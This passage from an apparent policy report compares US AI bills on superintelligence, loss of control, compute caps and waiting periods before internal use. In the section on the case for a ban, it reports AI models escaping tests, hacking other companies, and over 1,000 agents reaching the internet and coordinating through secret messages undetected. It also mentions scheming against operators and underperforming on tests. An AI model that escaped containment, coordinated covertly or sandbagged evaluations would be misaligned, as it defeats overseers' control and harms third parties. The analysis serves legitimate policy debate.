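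A superintelligent system that escaped and killed a large number of people would clearly meet this definition, but one that caused harm in other ways might not. Suppose a system stole $20 million from each of 200 banks. The total would be $4 billion, but each theft would be far below $1 billion. A state lawyer could argue that the thefts were a single incident, and the company would argue that they were 200 separate ones.

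A system could also do great harm while obeying its owner. If the owner used it to take over a country's politics by planning and arguing better than everyone else, the system would not have evaded anyone's control, and persuasion is not on the list of crimes. The July FRONTIER Act also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity.

Or companies and public agencies might hand over one decision after another to AI until people could no longer take them back. This could happen without anyone dying or losing property. Even a financial crash might not count, because the Act's definition of property excludes losses in share value. A risk also has to be foreseeable, which is a hard condition to apply to a system that plans much better than its developer.

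These texts address loss of control in two places. The definition of catastrophic risk lists evading control as one of three kinds of conduct, but it counts only if it could foreseeably lead to harm on a catastrophic scale. Loss of control is also a reportable incident, though under the state laws only if someone is killed or injured. Neither the state laws nor the July FRONTIER Act defines "loss of control."

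Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, defines superintelligence in seven ways. One is that a system "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which would include a customer-service chatbot that offers an unauthorised discount.

| | SB 53 and RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, July version | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act |
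|---|---|---|---|
| Harm at issue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | "Adverse AI incident", with no minimum harm |
| Single incident required | Yes | Yes | No |
| When loss of control counts as an incident | If it causes death or injury | Always | Always, including attempts |
| Definition of loss of control | None | None | Seven kinds of behaviour |

The broad definition causes few problems in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which uses it to decide what officials should test for. A ban that used the same definition would outlaw almost every chatbot on the market. The bill also counts a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and labour markets as an adverse incident, so it covers some gradual harms that the other texts omit.

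### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill on 29 September 2025. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that shows, or that someone could easily modify to show, all three of these characteristics:

1. It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
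3. It can potentially modify or improve its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

No duty in the bill depends on this definition. The bill covers a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations or takes steps to start such a run. The company would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data, weights and details of its training.

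The department would set up the programme within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Its testers would try to get the models to behave dangerously, partly in classified tests, and would estimate how likely each model was to cause an adverse incident. Each developer would get a formal report.

Under this bill, a company that did not take part could not release its model and would pay at least $1 million for each day of a violation. The same amount is the maximum ordinary fine under the July FRONTIER Act. But this bill sets no passing score, so a company that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly in every test.

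Under the bill, a developer's duties begin with the first steps towards a training run, so the department could ask for the weights of a half-trained model. No state law gives officials that power. The department could not then order the company to stop, however. The company could also legally use the model internally, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company.

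Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, and would then update it every year. The plan would have to:

- analyse the test results, including signs that models can copy themselves, scheme against their operators or automate AI development
- recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements
- propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically
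- assess whether the tested systems could escape human oversight or approach superintelligence

If superintelligence seemed likely, the programme would also have to develop options for managing it, "including potential nationalization". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* calls this perhaps the most controversial clause. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

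Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new money. It also predicts that the duty to hand over information, backed by fines, would certainly grow into active regulation. That seems likely, since the bill asks for licensing proposals, but Congress would have to vote on them first. In remarks on laws of this kind reported by Biometric Update, Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI warned that "pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough", and urged lawmakers to add incident reporting. The bill doesn't set up a standing system for reporting incidents.

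If Congress had passed the bill when it was introduced, the first plan would have arrived in September 2026, when it would have been useful, soon after AI models had escaped from tests at several companies. Passing the bill in 2027 would bring the first recommendations in 2028, which may be too late if recursive self-improvement begins in 2027.

### The Sanders-Casar ban

According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), no prominent American politician before Sanders had sought to outlaw superintelligence completely. He and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Its main parts are a permanent ban, a temporary pause on advanced AI and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence.

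The definition of superintelligence changed between Sanders and Casar's summary and the bill itself. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from 3 September, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill covers only systems that outperform people in *most* domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Under both versions, a system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

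The change matters because most people in the field would call a system that matches people artificial general intelligence (AGI), and reserve "superintelligence" for something beyond that. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its model Astra, and Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If it does qualify, it would probably be illegal under the September summary's wording. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill also uses "match or exceed", but its definition has two further conditions, and the bill doesn't ban anything.

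The ban covers much more than superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critique by Del Schlangen, explains that the bill also outlaws any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, and having any one of them is enough for a system to be banned. One is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions.

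The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to Stan. It would take effect immediately and last until the new department was fully staffed and had written its rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI.

| Stage | Unlawful under the permanent ban | Pause, and the rules after it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Funding a system with a precursor trait | No work on advanced AI during the pause; afterwards, a charter and a plan sent to the department |
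| Training | Developing superintelligence, or a system with a precursor trait | Same |
| Testing | Possessing a copy that shows a precursor trait | The department monitors for dangerous abilities |
| Internal deployment | Using superintelligence, or a system with a precursor trait | Same |
| Release | Offering either to others | The department's final approval |

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. That is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution.

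This bill restricts training far more than any other measure before Congress. The pause would stop even the 200-billion-parameter example model, which would cost perhaps $25 million in computing to train. Its length would depend heavily on politics. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department empty, while one who wanted development to resume could shorten it by filling them quickly and issuing minimal rules.

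### Testing the definitions on one model

Suppose the company trains its next model, C, with 5 × 10^26 operations. C proves theorems better than any mathematician and writes software better than any engineer, but it is only average at law, medicine and managing people, and it cannot do physical work.

C is over every compute threshold, so the state laws, the July FRONTIER Act, the Hawley-Blumenthal testing programme and the Sanders-Casar pause would all apply to it. It is much less clear whether C is superintelligent.

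C's failure at physical work probably doesn't matter, because both bills compare it with human cognitive performance. The word "most" is harder to apply. An evaluator who listed 20 professions might find C ahead of people in two of them. Another who used ten well-known benchmarks, six of which test mathematics or code, might find C ahead in 60 percent. The result depends just as much on which humans C is compared with. C is average at law compared with lawyers, but would beat nearly everybody who has never studied it.

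On the more natural reading, C is not superintelligent under either bill. To meet the Hawley-Blumenthal definition, it would also have to satisfy the other two conditions, on long autonomous work and self-modification.

The alternative test in the Sanders-Casar bill is whether C could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can check this directly, so evaluators would have to infer the answer from smaller tests, such as whether C can break into a bank's network or talk staff into giving up their passwords. They could reasonably disagree about what the results imply.

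Under the Sanders-Casar bill, C would have a precursor trait, because a model that writes software better than any engineer can almost certainly speed up AI research a great deal. Developing it would therefore be a crime even if everyone agreed that it was not superintelligent.

The bills also differ in who decides. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, Energy Department testers would give an opinion and Congress would decide how to respond. The proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban, but in a criminal case a jury would have to find beyond reasonable doubt that the model had a prohibited trait.

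The company can apply a compute test before training, because it can work out in advance that C will take 5 × 10^26 operations. It can forecast C's general ability roughly from earlier models, but it will not know whether C beats people in most domains until it has a usable copy to test, and possibly not even then. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal definition, a system also counts as superintelligence if someone could easily modify it to show the three characteristics. A model could therefore first meet the definition months after its release, because somebody wrote better software to run it.

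Precursor traits are easier to predict. If model B already does much of the company's research, managers should expect C to do more. Reason notes that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. The rule could also discourage testing, because a company that finds a trait would then possess an illegal system. According to the sponsors' September summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. A rule that protected companies while they reported and removed a trait would fix most of this problem.

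### The case for a ban

Supporters start from what the companies have admitted. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped and hacked other companies. It also describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet on their own in July and coordinated through tens of thousands of secret messages, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover. Companies had promised to stop or pause if their models became too capable for their safeguards, but the sponsors say none has taken meaningful steps to do so. Casar told reporters, according to Roll Call, that letting firms set commitments by their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

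These incidents show that companies cannot reliably contain the models they have. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, which might be easier or harder to control than today's models. The argument for a ban also depends on the claim that a mistake with superintelligence could be permanent. Regulators usually learn from accidents, but if a system that can outplan every government escapes, there may be nobody left who can apply the lesson, and a power to stop the model afterwards would be useless.

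Some people who build these systems accept that reasoning. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes two who endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn’t be playing such games". Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path.

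### The case against

The most damaging objection is that the bill is vague about what it bans. Schlangen points out that the sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is very close to the first precursor trait. By the sponsors' account, then, leading laboratories already have systems the bill would ban. He also cites the evaluator METR, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. People could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Schlangen notes that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

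A defender of the bill could reply that automating the process of AI research means automating all of it, which no model has done. A court might accept this, especially since American courts tend to read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. But nobody should have to risk 20 years in prison to find out how a court reads the bill. Regulators do work with loose standards such as "reasonable care", but these usually come with civil penalties and years of guidance. The bill would be much better if the department first had to designate a system as prohibited, after published tests, and only people who continued after that could go to prison.

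In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus opposes the bill as too broad, permanent and unilateral. He is nevertheless open to a pause lasting several years, and told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. He calls the bill naive about how hard it is to benchmark AI, and thinks authoritarians could manipulate its rules. He also says it concentrates on hypothetical dangers at the expense of current ones.

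That last complaint fits the announcement better than the bill, because several of the precursor traits, such as hacking and help with weapons, concern abilities that models already have to some degree. But addressing more current dangers would also mean banning more current systems, so the bill's sponsors cannot easily satisfy both Marcus and Schlangen.

A permanent ban would also give up the benefits of a safe superintelligence, which might include cures for diseases that have gone uncured for decades. Casar answered that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and said he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". Narrow tools could certainly continue, since a model trained only on proteins need not beat people in most domains. His answer is less convincing for general systems, because a model that can do original biology might well be able to help design a pathogen, and that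 ability is a precursor trait.

Marcus prefers wording from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, under which developers could build more capable general systems only if they can "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they have enough control. This gives companies a reason to solve the control problem, whereas under a permanent ban they would need a new act of Congress to proceed even with a perfect solution. But somebody must decide what "high assurance" means, and the authority could set the standard low under industry pressure or, out of fear, too high for any company to meet.

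The remaining objection is that development would move abroad. Marcus calls a unilateral ban "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". President Trump made the same point at the United Nations that September when he said "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the American ban would take effect regardless of what other countries did.

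Supporters of a ban can answer that no country benefits from being first to build something nobody can control. This is a good answer if superintelligence would be uncontrollable, because a catastrophe caused by an American developer would be no better than one caused by a Chinese developer. People who think careful developers have a fair chance of controlling it will find the answer much less persuasive and will worry about who builds it first. Whether people support the ban therefore depends largely on how likely they think control is. A bill's definition of superintelligence can't settle that question.

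Even sympathetic groups have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary", according to Roll Call. He had earlier asked Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable deal.

### The 2025 statement and public opinion

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable, and until it has "strong public buy-in". Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez later cited the statement in support of their moratorium on data centers, and the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) reproduces its wording.

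The statement is closer to Aguirre's conditional rule than to Sanders's permanent ban, so a person could consistently sign it and oppose the bill. It also leaves the legal definition of superintelligence to others. That was sensible for a public appeal, because many people could support it while disagreeing about details, but a legislature has to define the term.

The institute also polled 2,000 American adults that autumn. About 64 percent said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only about 5 percent wanted development to go as fast as possible. Only the second answer matches what Sanders proposes, so headlines that add the first two together overstate support for a ban. The question also left out prison terms, lost medical advances and competition with China, any of which would probably reduce support.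 But the poll came before the escapes of 2026, which may have made people more willing to accept a ban.

Cappelletti reported in September that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse in January unless its sponsors reintroduce it, and Casar already seems to be considering a narrower one. In November he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, and told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on that subject should be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. He would need to write a new definition, because the present bill uses "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, as Schlangen notes in Reason.

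## Limits on how fast companies may develop AI

Casar would have to define exactly when recursive self-improvement begins in order to ban it. A rule that slows AI research in general avoids much of that difficulty. Supporters call this "pacing", which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow without halting them completely. California legislators proposed both approaches on the same day. SB 27 would pace development, and KTVU describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

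Most frontier bills focus on whether a particular model is safe enough, which works badly if models arrive faster than anyone can study them. Suppose testers need four months to examine a model and a stronger one arrives every year. They have eight months to fix what they find before the next model arrives. If the pace doubles, they have two months. If it doubles again, the next model arrives before they finish testing the last one. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies, including his own, must slow the growth of capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up".

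### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best public evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached this figure. For eleven weeks between August and October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic. They interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

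The measurement uses Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

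The headline estimate is less certain than it appears. The speed-up fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason, but it means outsiders cannot check the finding that matters most for the argument about pacing.

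METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but he lists ways this could be wrong, including bottlenecks nobody has noticed yet. METR's work is good evidence that AI already does a meaningful part of the research at one leading company. It is much weaker evidence about timing, because METR's findings are consistent with both a 1.3x and a 3x speed-up, which imply very different futures.

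In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research without Anthropic recognizing it.

Forecasts that superintelligence could arrive soon have changed where advocates put their effort. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks it could arrive in early 2028 if nobody slows down. He argues that in many scenarios, avoiding a catastrophe requires aggressively pacing or pausing AI development within 6 to 12 months. He recommends lobbying California or the companies themselves, and would turn to Congress and the White House only after an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face incident.

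### Why companies say they need a law

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted governments to be able to slow this development, but did not set a date for doing so.

A company that thinks development is too fast can slow down on its own, but its rivals will then overtake it. White reports that Senator Becker, who introduced SB 27, said AI companies had told him how frightened they are of the current path. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke beside him, said companies skip even basic safety practices because they "are not willing to risk falling behind". A law that binds all the leading companies removes most of this problem, at least within the United States.

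Companies could also agree among themselves to slow down, but antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the engineers said the ban protected public safety.

In September, after Amodei called for a slowdown and other company leaders backed him, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The suit looks weak if it rests only on calls for government action, because American law lets competitors lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition. It would be much stronger if the companies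 had slowed down together.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to give companies guidance. A statutory limit would solve the antitrust problem more cleanly than an exemption or guidance, because a company can obey it without making an agreement with its competitors.

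### The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth

The draft SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's capabilities grow, or limit the inputs to development, which would presumably include computing power. CAISI could also require human oversight of development. These powers are broader than SB 27's initial limits, but the draft leaves the details to CAISI.

A limit on capability growth would directly restrict what legislators are worried about, but a company knows what a model can do only after training it. On Ho and colleagues' ability scale, the best models gained about 0.55 points a year. Suppose CAISI allowed 0.5 points a year, and a company whose best model scored 3.0 spent a year training a successor that it expected to score 3.4. If the successor scored 3.7, it would exceed the limit of 3.5 by 0.2 points. CAISI could make the company wait about five months, until the limit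 rose to 3.7, but somebody could steal or misuse the model's weights during that time.

A limit on growth would also give companies a reason to do badly on the tests. A limit on inputs avoids both problems, because a company decides in advance how much computing power to use. But this limit gets looser every year as algorithms improve.

Requiring human oversight can also limit how fast companies develop AI, depending on what the humans have to do. If 10,000 research agents each proposed ten experiments a day, and an employee needed ten minutes to review each proposal, the company would need more than 2,000 full-time reviewers. A rule requiring approval for every experiment would therefore slow automated research a great deal. If the rule required only a weekly summary, it would hardly slow the research, and a company could comply even if its staff understood very little of what the agents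 were doing.

Since most of the Act would take effect 18 months after passage, CAISI could probably not impose any of these limits before 2029.

### SB 27's cap on research computing

SB 27 would cap the share of a very large developer's computing power that goes to frontier research and development, but the bill leaves the percentage blank. Lifland and colleagues explain that training runs, experiments and AI agents that do research all count towards the cap. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that California's Office of Emergency Services would review the cap every quarter, and that Becker expects the bill to apply to the five fastest-moving companies.

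For example, a company might use 60 units of computing for research and 40 to serve customers, leaving aside computing for safety work. If the state set the cap at 45 percent, the company could comply by cutting research or by adding computing for customers. To keep all 60 units of research, it would need about 133 units in total (60 ÷ 0.45), so it would have to raise customer computing from 40 units to about 73.

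| Company's position | Research | Customers | Total | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cap | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% |
| Moves computing from research to customers | 45 | 55 | 100 | 45% |
| Keeps research and adds customers | 60 | 73 | 133 | 45% |
| Doubles its total computing | 90 | 110 | 200 | 45% |

A cap on the share does not limit the total amount of research. In the last row, the company complies with the law while doing 50% more research than it did before the cap.

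Companies' total computing is growing quickly. If this company's grew 2.6-fold a year with or without the cap, in line with Epoch AI's figure for the whole world, a 45 percent cap would keep its research computing about 3.6 months behind where it would otherwise be. A one-year delay would require a cap of about 23 percent. The delay to capabilities might be longer, because less research would also slow improvement in algorithms, or shorter, if the company dropped its least useful experiments.

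The quarterly reviews could make the cap much stricter, though companies would presumably oppose each cut. To hold research at 45 units while the total grew 2.6-fold over a year, the state would have to lower the cap from 45 percent to about 35 percent after one quarter, 28 percent after two, and 17 percent by the end of the year.

A percentage cap also treats companies unequally. A company with 1,000 units of computing could use 450 for research, ten times as much as a company with 100. A laboratory that had trained a large model but had no customers would have to find some quickly or leave more than half of its chips idle. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, supports parts of SB 27 but has mixed feelings about the bill because of its fractional cap. A fixed ceiling on research computing would remove the larger companies' advantage and stop the total from growing,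 but it would restrict the largest companies most, and they would certainly object.

From July 2027, the office could go beyond the cap by limiting the rate of progress in other ways and requiring companies to use a minimum share of their computing for safety. According to Mowshowitz, these powers might extend to absolute limits on how far capabilities advance.

Companies would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing among research, serving customers and reducing risk, as Newsweek describes. The reports would also cover what the companies' models can do and include surveys of staff on how much AI speeds up their work. That would give the public something like METR's data for every covered company, probably with fewer redactions.

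### Waiting periods

SB 27 would also make a company wait before using its newest model to help with frontier research. During the wait, the company could keep training the model, test it, sell it to customers, or use it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve its architectures or training methods.

The bill leaves the length of the wait blank, as it does the cap. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that a federal law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency make it much longer. That wait would apply only to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, while SB 27's covers every model a very large developer trains with more than 10^25 operations.

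Suppose the company from the earlier example already has model A. It finishes model B on 1 May and a stronger model every 60 days after that, with C on 30 June and D on 29 August. The table shows the best model its researchers could use on three dates.

| Date | Newest model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July | C | B | B | A |
| 10 August | C | C | B | B |
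| 20 September | D | D | C | B |

A 60-day wait keeps researchers one model behind, and a 90-day wait keeps them one or two behind. With a 14-day wait, they have the newest model most of the time.

Research continues during the 60-day wait, so the effect depends on how much better the newest model is than older ones. The wait therefore slows research more when models improve faster. At the rate Ho and colleagues measured, models gain about 0.09 points in 60 days, a small loss that is less than a tenth of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If progress became ten times as fast, models would gain about 0.9 points in that time, most of that difference.

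The waiting period also limits how many times a year the loop can repeat. If B must help to build C, and C must help to build D, a 60-day wait would allow at most six such steps a year, even if training took no time. A 14-day wait would allow 26. This is why Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

SB 27 counts time from the last change to a model's weights, so a company could save a copy each week and leave it unchanged. After the first 60 days, it would always have a copy between 60 and 67 days old. This would be a reasonable way to comply and would not defeat the rule.

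annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a version that would be easier to check. The company would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and could use that copy only for safety testing until the waiting period ended. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named copy early, for example to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage.

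Her version would not stop the company from training the next copy in the meantime. If it blocked training too, companies would have a reason to submit fewer copies for testing. They would also keep discovering better methods during the delay and could apply them all at once when it ended.

### What Amodei would and would not accept

Amodei's November essay proposes five principles: the waiting period, risk assessments, testing and auditing, giving evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and controlling the pace of frontier development more generally. Companies would have to complete a risk assessment every time they began training or internally deploying a new frontier model. This would fill much of the gap that the state laws leave before release. The government could block internal training as well as releases, through a defined process that prevented arbitrary decisions.

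He still opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely.

He sees recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. Anthropic has for years used AI for routine jobs such as writing code that filters data, and he does not want to ban those. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to go to the other extreme, where AI builds its successors without any human involvement or understanding. He proposes the waiting period as a way to separate the two.

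Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this so inadequate that he is almost lost for words. After the September essay, he compared Amodei to a man who drives through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h and proposes slowing to 50. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. Even if models were six generations away from a dangerous level, and each wait delayed the next generation by the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 84 days.

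Two groups have modelled the delay in more detail. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates when AI would fully automate AI research and when it could do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
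|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The delay can be longer than the wait itself because a slightly weaker research model slows every later step. Lifland assumed, generously, that the wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. He also found that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

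The two sets of results agree well, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so if that model is wrong about how much AI speeds up research, both are wrong in the same way. Still, they make it seem unlikely that a 60-day wait alone would provide the extra "year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. A much longer wait might, and his proposal would let an agency impose one.

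### How much time SB 27 might buy

Lifland and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, support SB 27 and have published the most detailed analysis of it so far. They advised the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, and are still in discussions with it. Their hopes for the bill may therefore be too high, but most of their analysis describes problems they want the legislature to fix.

They think the bill might, "quite optimistically," delay AI development by a year or so. The cap would slow research immediately, while the waiting period would matter more once AI did most of the research. Legislators could use the extra time to pass federal laws and negotiate with other countries, and researchers could use it to work on safety.

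They mainly criticize the exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 operations, which applies to both limits. Since new small models can outperform older large ones, a company could do its research with a small model during the wait and lose very little. It might also be able to move much of its research computing outside the cap by using small models.

The bill's timing is also a problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, thinks there is an even chance that AI will match the best human AI researchers by May 2027, and his colleagues expect it later that year. SB 27's limits would begin on 1 April, but California bills normally take effect the following January, so an April start would probably require a two-thirds vote in each chamber to pass the bill as an urgent measure. A delay of a few months could eliminate most of the bill's intended benefit if the forecasts are right,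 though legislators have time to write a better bill if the forecasts are several years too early.

Outsourcing could weaken both limits. In the illustration, the company could cut its own research from 60 units to 40 and sell the other 20 to a friendly startup that studied how to train better models. Its research share would fall to 40 percent, below the cap, but the two companies together would do as much research as before. The startup also would not have to wait before using the newest model. Lifland and colleagues worry that the large company would end up with the results. Counting research by closely connected customers would help, but the state would then have to examine what customers do with the models they rent.

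The bill would require independent verification of the monthly reports only from 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap starts and well after the reports begin. Until then, the Office of Emergency Services would have no power to audit a company. Companies could also choose how they count their computing, which would give them another way to report a lower share.

The penalties are hard to judge because the bill has blanks in it, including the percentage of revenue that a company could be fined. The attorney general could ask a court to order compliance, or seek a fine for each day of each violation of up to $1 million or that percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. Nobody would go to prison. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, $1 million a day is $365 million a year, or 0.7 percent of revenue, and a company might well pay that to keep its lead. If the legislature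 set the percentage at 1, the company would owe up to $500 million a day and would almost certainly obey.

### The case against pacing

Fear of losing to China is a stronger objection to pacing than to most rules on training, because pacing is meant to cause delay. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would set companies back about four months, which is also the average lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones. The wait could therefore erase most of the American lead if Chinese developers continued at full speed. They might also slow down somewhat, since they learn from American models, but nobody knows by how much.

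Lifland partly agrees. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he wants the United States to pause, show China that it is serious, and negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Opponents can fairly reply that SB 27 would use up some of the lead before anyone knew whether China would negotiate. Supporters think the United States will have little credibility in such talks until it has restrained its own companies. Both claims are plausible, and there is very little evidence to decide between them.

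wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, makes an economic argument against a pause. AI progress depends on better chips and on growing investment, and investment depends on the mood of the market. If a pause broke the momentum, money would leave the industry and might not come back for a long time. On this view, never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because everyone alive today would eventually die of causes that it might have cured.

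This argument is stronger against a moratorium than against SB 27. Under the cap, a company can keep buying chips if it uses more of them to serve paying customers. The waiting period also lets a company sell a new model immediately, so a hospital or a drug developer would not have to wait for it. But investors value AI companies largely for the future models they expect, and a cap that the state could tighten every quarter would make those models harder to predict.

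Another objection is that the numbers would be set by the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. SB 27 would give it great influence over one of the largest industries in the world, and the bill so far leaves the most important percentages blank. Mowshowitz says he would not have endorsed a bill like this a year ago, because he would have worried that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He supports it now because he thinks the danger is close enough to justify that risk. Someone who agrees with him about the bill's risks but expects recursive self-improvement in ten years could reasonably vote against it.

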